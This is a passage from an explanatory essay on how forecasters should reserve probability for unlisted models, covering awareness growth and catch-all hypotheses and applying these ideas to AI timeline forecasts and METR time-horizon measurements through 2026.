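They fix this by withholding that credit. In their forward-looking version, a new hypothesis gets the same likelihood on past data as the agent's own predictions achieved at the time. Its posterior on arrival therefore equals its prior, and only later data can raise it. With a limited reserve, this restores the guarantee for predictions of the next observation. It is still unknown whether the guarantee also holds for events arbitrarily far in the future.

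Under this repair, if contamination enters with a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the first five tests don't count, the inspector needs five more positives before it becomes more probable than the dirty kitchen. That seems too strict for a simple explanation whose prior she could have estimated beforehand, but about right for an elaborate one built to match the record. Sterkenburg and de Heide also admit that their endless stream of false hypotheses is unrealistic, since scientists usually look for new ideas only when the current ones fit badly. Their result is a good reason to distrust someone who revises a theory after every surprise and each time claims the whole record as support.

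### Can anyone put a number on the catch-all?

Philosophers call coming to consider a new possibility "awareness growth", and many think it refutes orthodox Bayesianism. They argue that the orthodox theory needs a catch-all to make room for new possibilities, but nobody can sensibly give a catch-all a probability because nobody knows its content, so the theory must be rejected. Wenmackers and Romeijn depart from orthodoxy by leaving the catch-all's probability indefinite. The philosopher Chloé de Canson defends the orthodox view in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024).

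The defence starts from the point that someone can have evidence about how probable a hypothesis is without knowing what it contains. A person who has never heard of short stories might receive a wrapped book and think it may be a novel or a collection of poems. If the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think the book is probably something else, even though they can't say what. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many past theories have failed can reasonably expect today's to fail too.

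Other hypotheses can be as hard to understand or assess as the catch-all. Someone without training in physics may understand "supersymmetry" no better than "some other theory". Anyone who gives a probability to rain must also give one to no rain. De Canson holds that the catch-all comes from this same requirement, and that a Bayesian needs it whether or not new ideas are coming.

On this account, awareness growth means that a person can make more distinctions. Learning about short stories splits "other" into "short stories" and "something else", just as learning about prose poems would split "poems" into verse and prose.

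This defence refutes the claim that catch-alls can never be assessed. It helps less with Barnard's penny, because a record of failed theories suggests that the current one may be wrong without showing much about what its replacement would predict for the next toss. De Canson replies that many ordinary hypotheses are also hard to connect to the evidence, and that a set of probabilities may suit such cases better than a single number. Romanovskiy argues against giving the catch-all either a prior or a likelihood, and denies that a rational person must always include a catch-all.

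### When the old ratios should change

Splitting a possibility leaves open what should happen to the other probabilities. Wenmackers and Romeijn's second rule is a case of a more general proposal by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, who named it reverse Bayesianism. If $P$ is a person's probability function before they become aware of something new and $P^+$ is the one after, then for any two incompatible possibilities $A$ and $B$ that they had already considered,

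$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)}$$

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson give an example where it seems right to keep the ratio of two probabilities fixed. Someone who has considered only thrillers and comedies thinks tonight's film is twice as likely to be in German as in French. Realising that it might be a drama gives them no reason to change that ratio. But Steele and Stefánsson deny that rationality always requires fixed ratios.

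Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, gives a simple counterexample. You are staying with Bob, a tenant who lives with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You assign a probability of one half to the landlord and one half to Bob, so "a tenant" also gets one half. Then you realize there might be another tenant. If the landlord and "a tenant" keep their 1 to 1 ratio, each stays at one half. If the landlord and Bob also keep theirs, Bob stays at one half too, so the other tenant must have probability zero.

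Steele and Stefánsson's restricted rule keeps a ratio fixed only when the new possibility is irrelevant to it, in a sense they define formally. This lets the probability of "a tenant" rise relative to the landlord's, for example with 40% for the landlord, 40% for Bob and 20% for the other tenant. But Mahtani has another example with the same logical structure. You are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then realise that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The restricted rule keeps heads and lion equal, so any probability for Stonehenge pushes heads below one half, which is absurd for a fair coin. Heads should stay at one half, and all of Stonehenge's probability should come from the lion's.

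Since the two cases have the same form, a rule based only on the logical relations and the old probabilities can't get both right. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds by separating two stages. A person first works out how the new possibility changes what they are considering, and only then extends their probabilities to it. Schipper (2025) allows a more drastic change, in which a new idea can lead someone who was not fully confident in their prior to replace it.

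The food inspector could make a similar mistake. Her second update rule keeps "dirty kitchen" 3.2 million times as probable as "clean kitchen", but both hypotheses include the assumption that the strips work. If the strips are contaminated, the kitchen is as likely to be clean as it was before the tests. With a prior of 1 in 1,000 on contamination, the probability that the kitchen is clean rises from 3 in 10 million to 43%. The inspector would close the restaurant because of a bad batch of strips if she applied the fixed ratio to the kitchen itself.

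## How much probability to keep for unlisted models

The food inspector could leave the catch-all's probability indefinite because she only had to compare the hypotheses on her list. A forecaster who must say how likely AGI is by 2036 can't, because the forecast would then be indefinite too.

### How a reserve grows after a surprise

Call the reserve $\varepsilon$, which was Lindley's letter for it. Let $p$ be the probability that the listed model gave to the data (or the weighted average, if there are several models), and let $q$ be the probability of the same data under the catch-all. By Bayes' rule,

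$$P(\text{catch-all} \mid \text{data}) = \frac{\varepsilon q}{\varepsilon q + (1-\varepsilon)p}$$

Suppose the model gave this year's results a 4% chance and the catch-all gave them 30%. A reserve of 10% then rises to 45%, and a reserve of 1% rises to 7%. If the model had given the results only a 0.1% chance, the 10% reserve would have risen to 97%.

The forecaster can read $p$ off the model but has to guess $q$. The table shows the reserve after the update for several guesses.

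| Guess for $q$ | $p$ = 4%, reserve 10% | $p$ = 4%, reserve 1% | $p$ = 0.1%, reserve 10% | $p$ = 0.1%, reserve 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 0.25% | 53% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 22% | 2.5% | 92% | 50% |
| 30% | 45% | 7.0% | 97% | 75% |
| 100% | 74% | 20% | 99% | 91% |

After a mild surprise, the updated probability of the unlisted models depends mostly on the guess about how likely the surprise was under them. With a 10% reserve and $p$ at 4%, the updated probability ranges from under 3% to 74%. After a severe surprise, the same reserve rises to more than one half in every row.

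The guess is less arbitrary if the forecaster makes it in advance, because the catch-all's probabilities for all possible results must add up to 100%. Suppose next year's progress could be much slower than expected, roughly as expected, or much faster. The model gives these results 4%, 92% and 4%, and the catch-all gives them 30%, 40% and 30%. A surprise in either direction raises a 10% reserve to 45%, and an ordinary year lowers it to 4.6%. A forecaster who waits for each result and then decides that "something else" would have made it likely is in effect using one of Jaynes's "sure thing" hypotheses.

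Three ordinary years in a row would cut the reserve to 0.9%, and a surprise in the fourth would raise it only to 6.4%. But an unlisted model in which progress follows the old trend for three years and then departs from it would have predicted the ordinary years as well as the listed model did. Those years are no evidence against it, so the forecaster should not shrink the part of the reserve held for such models.

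### What a reserve does to a forecast

If the model gives AGI a probability $F$ by some date and the catch-all gives it $r$, the combined forecast is

$$(1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon r$$

Davidson's model gives an 8% probability of AGI by 2036. With 20% reserved for a catch-all covering unlisted models, the forecast is 6.4% if the catch-all rules AGI out by then and 26.4% if it makes AGI certain. The width of this range always equals the reserve, so a low forecast has much more room to rise than to fall.

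After a surprise that raises the reserve to 45%, the range for the same 8% runs from 4.4% to about 50%. A forecaster with no view about $r$ then has almost no forecast. The forecaster could reasonably set $r$ to the probability they would give if the model had never existed. If that is 15%, the 20% reserve turns the model's 8% into 9.4%.

### Cromwell's rule

In 1650 Oliver Cromwell implored the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley named Cromwell's rule after this plea; it says that nobody should assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything except a logical truth or falsehood. He suggested leaving a small probability, perhaps one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese. If you assigned it zero, even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change your mind.

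A reserve of one in a million does protect against gross failures. The forecaster who listed doubling times of 6, 7 and 8 months assigned a probability of about 2.6 in 10 million to a reading of 3.6 or lower. If the probability under the catch-all was 30%, a single such reading raises the reserve from one in a million to 54%.

A reserve of one in a million helps very little with ordinary failures. A result with a 4% chance under the model raises it to only 7.5 in a million, and the forecaster would need seven such surprises in a row before the reserve passed one half. If the results come once a year, that takes seven years. Two surprises are enough to raise a 10% reserve to 86%. Under Cromwell's rule the reserve should not be zero, but a forecaster of AI progress also needs to know how large it should be.

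### How often arguments fail

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, looked for evidence about how often careful arguments go wrong. They were concerned with catastrophes to which experts give tiny probabilities. Let $X$ be the catastrophe, $A$ the event that the expert's argument is sound, and $\varepsilon$ the chance that it is flawed. The expert's calculation yields only $P(X \mid A)$, but a decision depends on

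$$P(X) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(X \mid A) + \varepsilon\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

This is the combined forecast above, with the chance that the argument is flawed as the reserve. Suppose a report estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the total chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

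*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to how courts should treat particle colliders. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano had spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of a mistake in the physics would be vastly larger than that, so we can learn little about the real risk from his figure.

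To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues gathered several kinds of record:

- Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. A statistical model put the rate at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Since many serious errors never lead to a retraction, this is a lower bound.
- Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues infer that one slip per thousand simple calculations is a fair guess for risk analysts.
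- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly of rounding or transcription.

Small error rates add up over a long argument. A safety analysis for an earlier collider at Brookhaven took about 30 steps to bound the risk at 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed, over a million times that bound. The analysis did have a gap. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody would have been around to observe the alternative. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this only after the collider had been running for five years.

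Besides errors in an argument's arithmetic, Ord and colleagues also consider failures in its background theory and in the model built from that theory. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because the theory of his day did not include radioactive decay, which heats the planet from within. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted.

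A timeline forecaster could estimate the reliability of each part of the argument separately. In an invented example, the background theory has a 95% chance of being adequate, the model has an 80% chance if the theory is adequate, and the calculations have a 98% chance of being right. The argument then has a 74% chance of holding up, which leaves a reserve of 26%. "Adequate" here means accurate enough for the purpose, which is the right standard for a reserve because every timeline model is wrong in some detail. The model's 80% lowers the total most, and retraction rates don't measure it. It depends on how well people understand what produces AI progress, which they understand much less well than drug doses. The rates that Ord and colleagues collected are therefore best treated as a minimum for the reserve.

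One objection to their argument is that a possible flaw in an estimate could just as well lower the probability as raise it. They agree in general, but when an expert's figure is close to zero, practically any other figure is higher, and when it is close to one, practically any other is lower. A forecast of 8% or 50% for AGI is at neither extreme, so the forecaster needs a separate reason to think that the unlisted models imply earlier or later dates.

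### Past misses and unseen kinds

A record of how often similar forecasts missed would be better evidence than retraction rates. Suppose that 90% intervals from a certain kind of model have contained the outcome only 70% of the time. Sound models would have missed 10% of the time, so unsound ones must account for the rest. If $m$ is how often an unsound model misses, then

$$0.30 = 0.10\,(1-\varepsilon) + m\,\varepsilon$$

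The reserve comes to 22% if unsound models always miss and 40% if they miss 60% of the time.

Such records are usually short. A perfectly calibrated forecaster misses three or more of ten 90% intervals about 7% of the time. Ten forecasts about the same two years of AI progress, such as those for 2025 and 2026, are also far from independent. Until AGI arrives, the record can cover only intermediate results. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend checking a method for predicting rare disasters by seeing whether it correctly predicts smaller, more common ones.

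Another idea comes from counting species. In 1953 I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. The estimate is the number of kinds observed exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 12 of them are the only specimens of their species. Any one of the 100 would have been new to a collection of the other 99 only if it is one of those 12, so the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 12%.

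Applied to timeline models, the method used for butterflies estimates the chance that the next published model will be of a new kind, not the chance that the truth is. If three of 20 published models were the only ones of their kind, that estimate would be 15%. The method also suits butterflies better because they are roughly random draws from a population, whereas forecasters read and borrow from each other. The estimate also depends on who sorts the models, since it is 100% if every model counts as its own kind and zero if they all count as one.

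The method would work somewhat better if applied to the causes of past misses, because those observations come from events rather than from authors. If five of twelve misses had a cause that appeared only once, the chance that the next miss has a new cause is about 42%. However, someone still has to decide what caused each miss, and twelve is a small sample.

### What Davidson and Cotra set aside

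Davidson gives an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible in his central and high estimates, and 20% in his low one. This hypothesis is narrower than a catch-all because it makes definite predictions. Under it, the probability of a year without AGI is always 100% ($q = 1$ in the formulas above), and the probability of AGI by any date is zero ($r = 0$). The weight reserved for it can therefore only lower the forecast, and that weight grows with every year that AGI fails to arrive.

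Davidson calculated how a 20% starting weight would have grown between 1956 and 2020, with each calendar year as a trial.

| First-trial probability | Weight on "impossible" in 2020 | AGI by 2036 with no weight on "impossible" | AGI by 2036 with a 20% starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 16% | 7.7% |
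| 1/10 | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |

The reserve formula reproduces the second column. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the chance of 64 years without AGI was 12.3%, so the weight becomes 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.123), or 67%. The 1/10 prior, the most optimistic in the table, therefore ends with a lower forecast than the 1/100 prior.

Davidson considers that jump implausibly large and takes it as a strong reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1/20. That is fair, but the jump also comes from considering only two hypotheses, that AGI is fairly easy or that it is impossible. If half of the remaining 80% goes to a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead, the weight on "impossible" reaches 41% rather than 67%. Decades of failure are also what we would expect if AGI is possible but hard, and when that hypothesis is left out, the probability it would have gained goes to "impossible".

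*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra quantified this as economic growth about ten times faster than today's. Her six anchors are different guesses at how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. The largest is the computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons evolved.

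She gave about a 10% chance that the true requirement exceeds even this evolution anchor. She thought 25% would be defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50% or more. One of her reasons was that AI systems had already matched some evolved abilities with far less computation. Training AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ operations, fewer than she estimated animals performed in one second of evolution.

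The anchors don't imply how much more computation would be needed if they were all too low, so Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in that case. She called this assumption somewhat conservative. It lowers a 50% forecast from the anchors alone to 45%.

Cotra did not set aside similar probability for the chance that every anchor was too high. She gave almost no probability to a training requirement below the 10²³ operations used for AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of anything up to 10²⁷, because a company would probably have trained such a system already if so little computation were enough.

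### Reserves that point one way

Cotra had a reason to treat the two ends differently. Her lowest anchor already included amounts of computation that companies could afford in 2020, and the lack of a transformative system was evidence that those amounts were not enough. But her reserve covered only the computation needed for training. The forecast also depended on computing prices, spending and better algorithms, and she could have been wrong about those in either direction.

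In Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said that transformative AI might come sooner than her model implied, for instance through many specialised systems instead of one large one, or later, for lack of suitable training data. She called the uncertainty from outside the model considerable but smaller than the uncertainty within it, which spanned about 22 orders of magnitude in the computation required. The published estimates support this comparison. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her probabilities for 2036 as 2% on conservative assumptions, 18% as a best guess and 45% on aggressive ones. That is a range of 43 percentage points, whereas keeping 10% of the probability for unlisted models can move a forecast by at most 10.

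Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* reports that she also thought the model gave too much probability to the near future, because of bottlenecks such as regulation, and too little to the distant future, by which time researchers would probably have found other routes. A single reserve that only delays arrival can't represent both errors.

So far Cotra's forecast seems to have erred by being too late, and she kept no probability for unlisted models that would give earlier dates. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and her report's conclusion was about twenty years too late even though most of its disputed assumptions held up. Since AGI has not arrived, that assessment compares her forecast with newer forecasts, but Cotra herself had moved to 2040 by 2022.

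People who expect fast progress also reserve probability in only one direction. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* gives 2025 to 2040 as the most likely period for transformative AI, then adds weight to later dates for wars, pandemics, economic disruption and "unknown unknowns". Wars and pandemics may well cause delays, but unknown unknowns have no obvious direction, because they include unforeseen breakthroughs.

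Besides shifting the forecast, a one-sided reserve can fail when the forecaster needs it. Suppose the catch-all contains only slow models, and progress is much faster than expected. Suppose also that this result had a probability of 4% under the listed model and 0.4% under the slow catch-all. A 10% reserve then falls to 1.1%, and the forecaster becomes more confident in the listed model even though it predicted the result poorly.

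A forecaster can avoid this by splitting the reserve, with 5% on "faster than every listed model" and 5% on "slower than every listed model". Suppose the fast result had a 60% chance under the first and almost none under the second. After the result, the faster part rises to 45% and the slower part falls to almost zero. If the chance of AGI by some date is 8% under the model, 40% under the faster part and zero under the slower part, the overall forecast rises from 9.2% to 23%. The two parts need not be equal, but a forecaster who sets one to zero should be able to explain why nothing unforeseen could push in that direction.

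### Is a model with a large reserve still useful?

A forecaster who keeps half the probability for "something else" can accommodate almost any result. If the model gives an event an 8% chance, the overall forecast could be anywhere from 4% to 54%, so it is reasonable to question whether the model is useful.

Adding models can shrink the reserve. In response to the complaint that the chance of a flaw never disappears, Ord and colleagues answered that a second, independent argument reduces it. Two models that each have a 20% chance of being inadequate will both fail only 4% of the time if their faults are unrelated. If the second fails in half the cases where the first does, both fail 10% of the time. Timeline models often share faults, and Davidson's borrows some of Cotra's forecasts. Cotra's six anchors overlap even more, since they all treat computing power as the main constraint. *Roodman's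 thoughts on biological anchors* quotes a review by the economist David Roodman, which described her mixture of contradictory frameworks as expressing "radical uncertainty" about which of them is right. Mixing the frameworks accounts for that uncertainty, but not for a mistake they all share.

A model may also provide a useful bound even if its central forecast is poor. Epoch AI notes that training one enormous system is an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI, so the date when that training becomes affordable can serve as a soft upper limit on the arrival date. If someone found an easier route, the central forecast would be wrong but the limit would still hold.

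How large the reserve can be before a model stops being useful depends on the decision. The combined forecast can never fall below $(1-\varepsilon)F$, whatever the unlisted models imply. Cotra told Filan that her employer, the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wanted to know whether transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. If a model gives 18%, the answer is yes even with a 40% reserve, because 60% of 18% is 10.8%. If a model gives 8%, even a 20% reserve leaves the question open, because the combined forecast could be anywhere from 6.4% to 26.4%. The funder would then have to estimate the probability under the unlisted models.

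## AI forecasts of 2025 and 2026 against the results

Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 provide the best record so far of past misses for a forecaster setting a reserve. They cover benchmark scores, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can do.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including five he had made on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

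| Quantity | Todd's forecast | Latest result | Inside Todd's interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% in September 2026 | No |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% at end of 2025 | No |
| Task length AI completes 80% of the time | 6 hours by end of 2026 (range about 5 to 9) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 | On track |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 | Yes, for 2025 |
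| Yearly revenue of leading AI companies | 225 billion dollars by end of 2026 | 100 billion in July 2026, for OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes |

FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro of competitive programming problems. The scores on both were far above Todd's intervals, although he had expected faster progress than most of the panel. Most panellists expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars of annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies passed that figure by July. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and that company leaders had been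 slightly too optimistic.

The forecast that was off by the most years came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems.

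A median of 2054 doesn't show how surprised those researchers should have been, because someone with that median could still have given 2026 a reasonable chance. Todd's own forecast is easier to judge because he had put the probability at 7% by the end of 2027. He was surprised, but not so much that he had to discard everything he believed about AI.

Todd traces his misses to two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the faster pace continued. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. If the odds of solving a problem double every few months, a score that starts at 2% needs five doublings to reach 40% but only four more to reach 91%. A forecaster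 who sees the first few doublings and draws a straight line through the scores will predict later scores that are much too low.

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also makes slow forecasts look worse than fast ones. If someone predicts 90 billion dollars by December, the forecast is known to be too low as soon as revenue passes that figure, which could happen in July, but it can't be judged too high until December. Todd's revenue forecast of 225 billion may still prove too high, as he acknowledges. Early scoring can't explain a score of 94% against a forecast of 32%, but it is a reason not to read much into how many of the early misses were in the same direction.

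### Forecasts that were too fast

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the pace predicted for 2025. At that rate, a change that takes a year in the scenario would take about 18 months in reality. By July 2026, they had revised the figure to about 75% based on more data.

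The 65% figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the predictions. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, but if each prediction counts separately, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. They prefer the category averages. The scenario describes a single path with no interval around it, and Todd notes that this path was its authors' most likely one, not their median. The grade therefore measures how far the path was from the actual results, not how improbable the authors should have found those results.

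The individual results vary a lot:

- On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, AI 2027 predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted rise.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about 20 billion dollars, slightly more than the 18 billion predicted.
- OpenAI reached a valuation of 500 billion dollars by October 2025, when the scenario had it doing so in June.
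- The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

The time-horizon result shows why forecasters should record exactly which prediction they are testing. The data fall well short of the published forecast but almost perfectly match the one the authors had meant to publish.

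In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and had thought such progress might produce a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. METR's estimate for GPT-5, released that month, was 2.3 hours, with an interval from 1.1 to 4.7. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without the very large jumps he had considered possible.

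Forecasts can also be about right on benchmarks but too fast for ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had released on AI performance in their internal work. At 80% success, estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The ratios were 111 and 114 for the original AI 2027 scenario. A large gap is not surprising, because real work is messier than METR's tasks. But a timeline model that goes straight from benchmark horizons to the automation of research assumes a much smaller one.

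### Cotra's forecast and a changing yardstick

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The best system at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but she raised her median above that because the recent pace might be faster.

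In February, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6. On March 5, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

The measurement alone could not justify that revision, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covered Cotra's whole forecast range and reached down to roughly what Opus 4.5 had scored. Cotra didn't take the number literally and relied more on the underlying results. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

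The width of the interval comes from how METR calculates a horizon. It fits a curve for the chance that a system succeeds at a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a system solves nearly everything in the set, few tasks are hard enough to show where the curve crosses 50%, and results on easy tasks influence the estimate too much. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. This lowered the estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to be shallow enough to fit those failures. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, reduced the estimate to about 7 hours.

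Errors in the task lengths add to the problem. METR had to estimate how long some tasks take people, and it found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Correcting for this noise might lower the leading horizons by 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. But ErnestScribbler found that horizons rise by 28% to 47% if the calculation takes account of people who tried a task and failed.

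By November METR had a new set with harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public systems reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. That is close to the 24 hours Cotra had predicted in January and far below the 100 she guessed in March. The result confirms the January forecast only if 27 hours on the new tasks means the same as 27 hours on the old ones, and it may not. If the February estimate of 12 hours was right and the horizon then doubled every 3.6 months, it would have been about 68 hours by late November. The gap could be due to the new tasks, an overestimate in February, or slower progress since.

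To separate these explanations, a forecaster needs results for the same systems on both sets of tasks. METR published some for an earlier revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 systems. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Most of the new estimates lay within the old intervals, but the trend since 2023 became steeper because recent systems moved up and older ones moved down. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions. Forecasters should therefore specify the set of tasks as well as the number of hours when they predict a time horizon.

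### Telling a break in the trend from noise

Todd's main mistake was misjudging whether a speed-up would last. The usual tool for studying a break in a trend is a change-point model, which allows the slope of a line to change at an unknown date. In an invented example, a forecaster has eight readings of the time horizon, taken six months apart, and records each as the number of doublings above a fixed length. A steady doubling time is a straight line on this scale.

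| Month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 7.9 | 10.1 |

The best single straight line through the readings has a doubling time of 4.3 months. Its error, the sum of the readings' squared distances from the line, is 3.19.

**Fit a line with a bend.** Choose a break date $\tau$ and fit

$$y = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\,t-\tau)$$

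The slope is $b$ before the break and $b+c$ after it. With the break at month 24, the error falls to 0.18. The doubling time drops from 6.2 months before the break to 2.9 months after it.

Month 24 is the best choice for the break. Moving it to month 18 leaves an error of 0.83, and moving it to month 30 leaves 0.99.

**Charge for the extra flexibility.** A line that can bend always fits at least as well as one that can't. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, handles this with a penalty for each parameter. For $n$ readings, $k$ parameters and an error of $R$, it is

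$$\text{BIC} = n\ln(R/n) + k\ln n$$

and lower is better. The bent line has two extra parameters, $c$ and $\tau$, so it wins only if it divides the error by more than $n^{2/n}$. That is 1.7 for eight readings, and here the bend divides the error by 18.

**The evidence for a break should not depend on a single reading.** With only the first six readings, the BIC would already favour a break, because the line can bend at month 24 and pass exactly through the sixth. That reading would be the only evidence for the new pace, and an error in it would look just like a break. With all eight readings, the forecaster can drop the last one and still find the break.

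A model can be tested on data not used to fit it. The two fits' predictions for the horizon a year after the last reading differ by a factor of 4.5, so later data can soon show which is more accurate.

Searching over break dates makes noise more likely to look like a break, and the BIC does not fully correct for this. A forecaster can simulate many straight-line series with the same scatter, run the same search on each, and count how often the fit improves by at least as much as it did on the real data.

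### Faster progress since 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied a more thorough version of this method to four measures of capability. It compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well it predicted the following months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. They had decided beforehand to focus on forecasts six months ahead. They also dropped observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

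There is strong evidence that progress sped up on three measures: Epoch's index of many benchmarks (the ECI), METR's 50% time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best predictor across the three was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted the results nearly as well, so the evidence for the speed-up is much stronger than the evidence for any particular future path.

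The fourth measure, built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no speed-up. The benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions companies have not trained their systems for. The measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break in the trend.

METR's estimates show how much the doubling time depends on the starting date and the tasks.

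| Data | Doubling time in days | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original tasks | 196 | 162 to 223 |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 | 129 to 211 |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 | 107 to 161 |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 | – |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 | – |

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. None of the forecaster's candidates, 6, 7 and 8 months, fits this estimate. It is well below the interval for the whole period since 2019, which refutes the model in which the pace never changes. But it is close to what METR's data since 2024 had already shown, so it gives no sign of a second speed-up during 2026.

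The slowdown that some people expected had not happened by November 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a system practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

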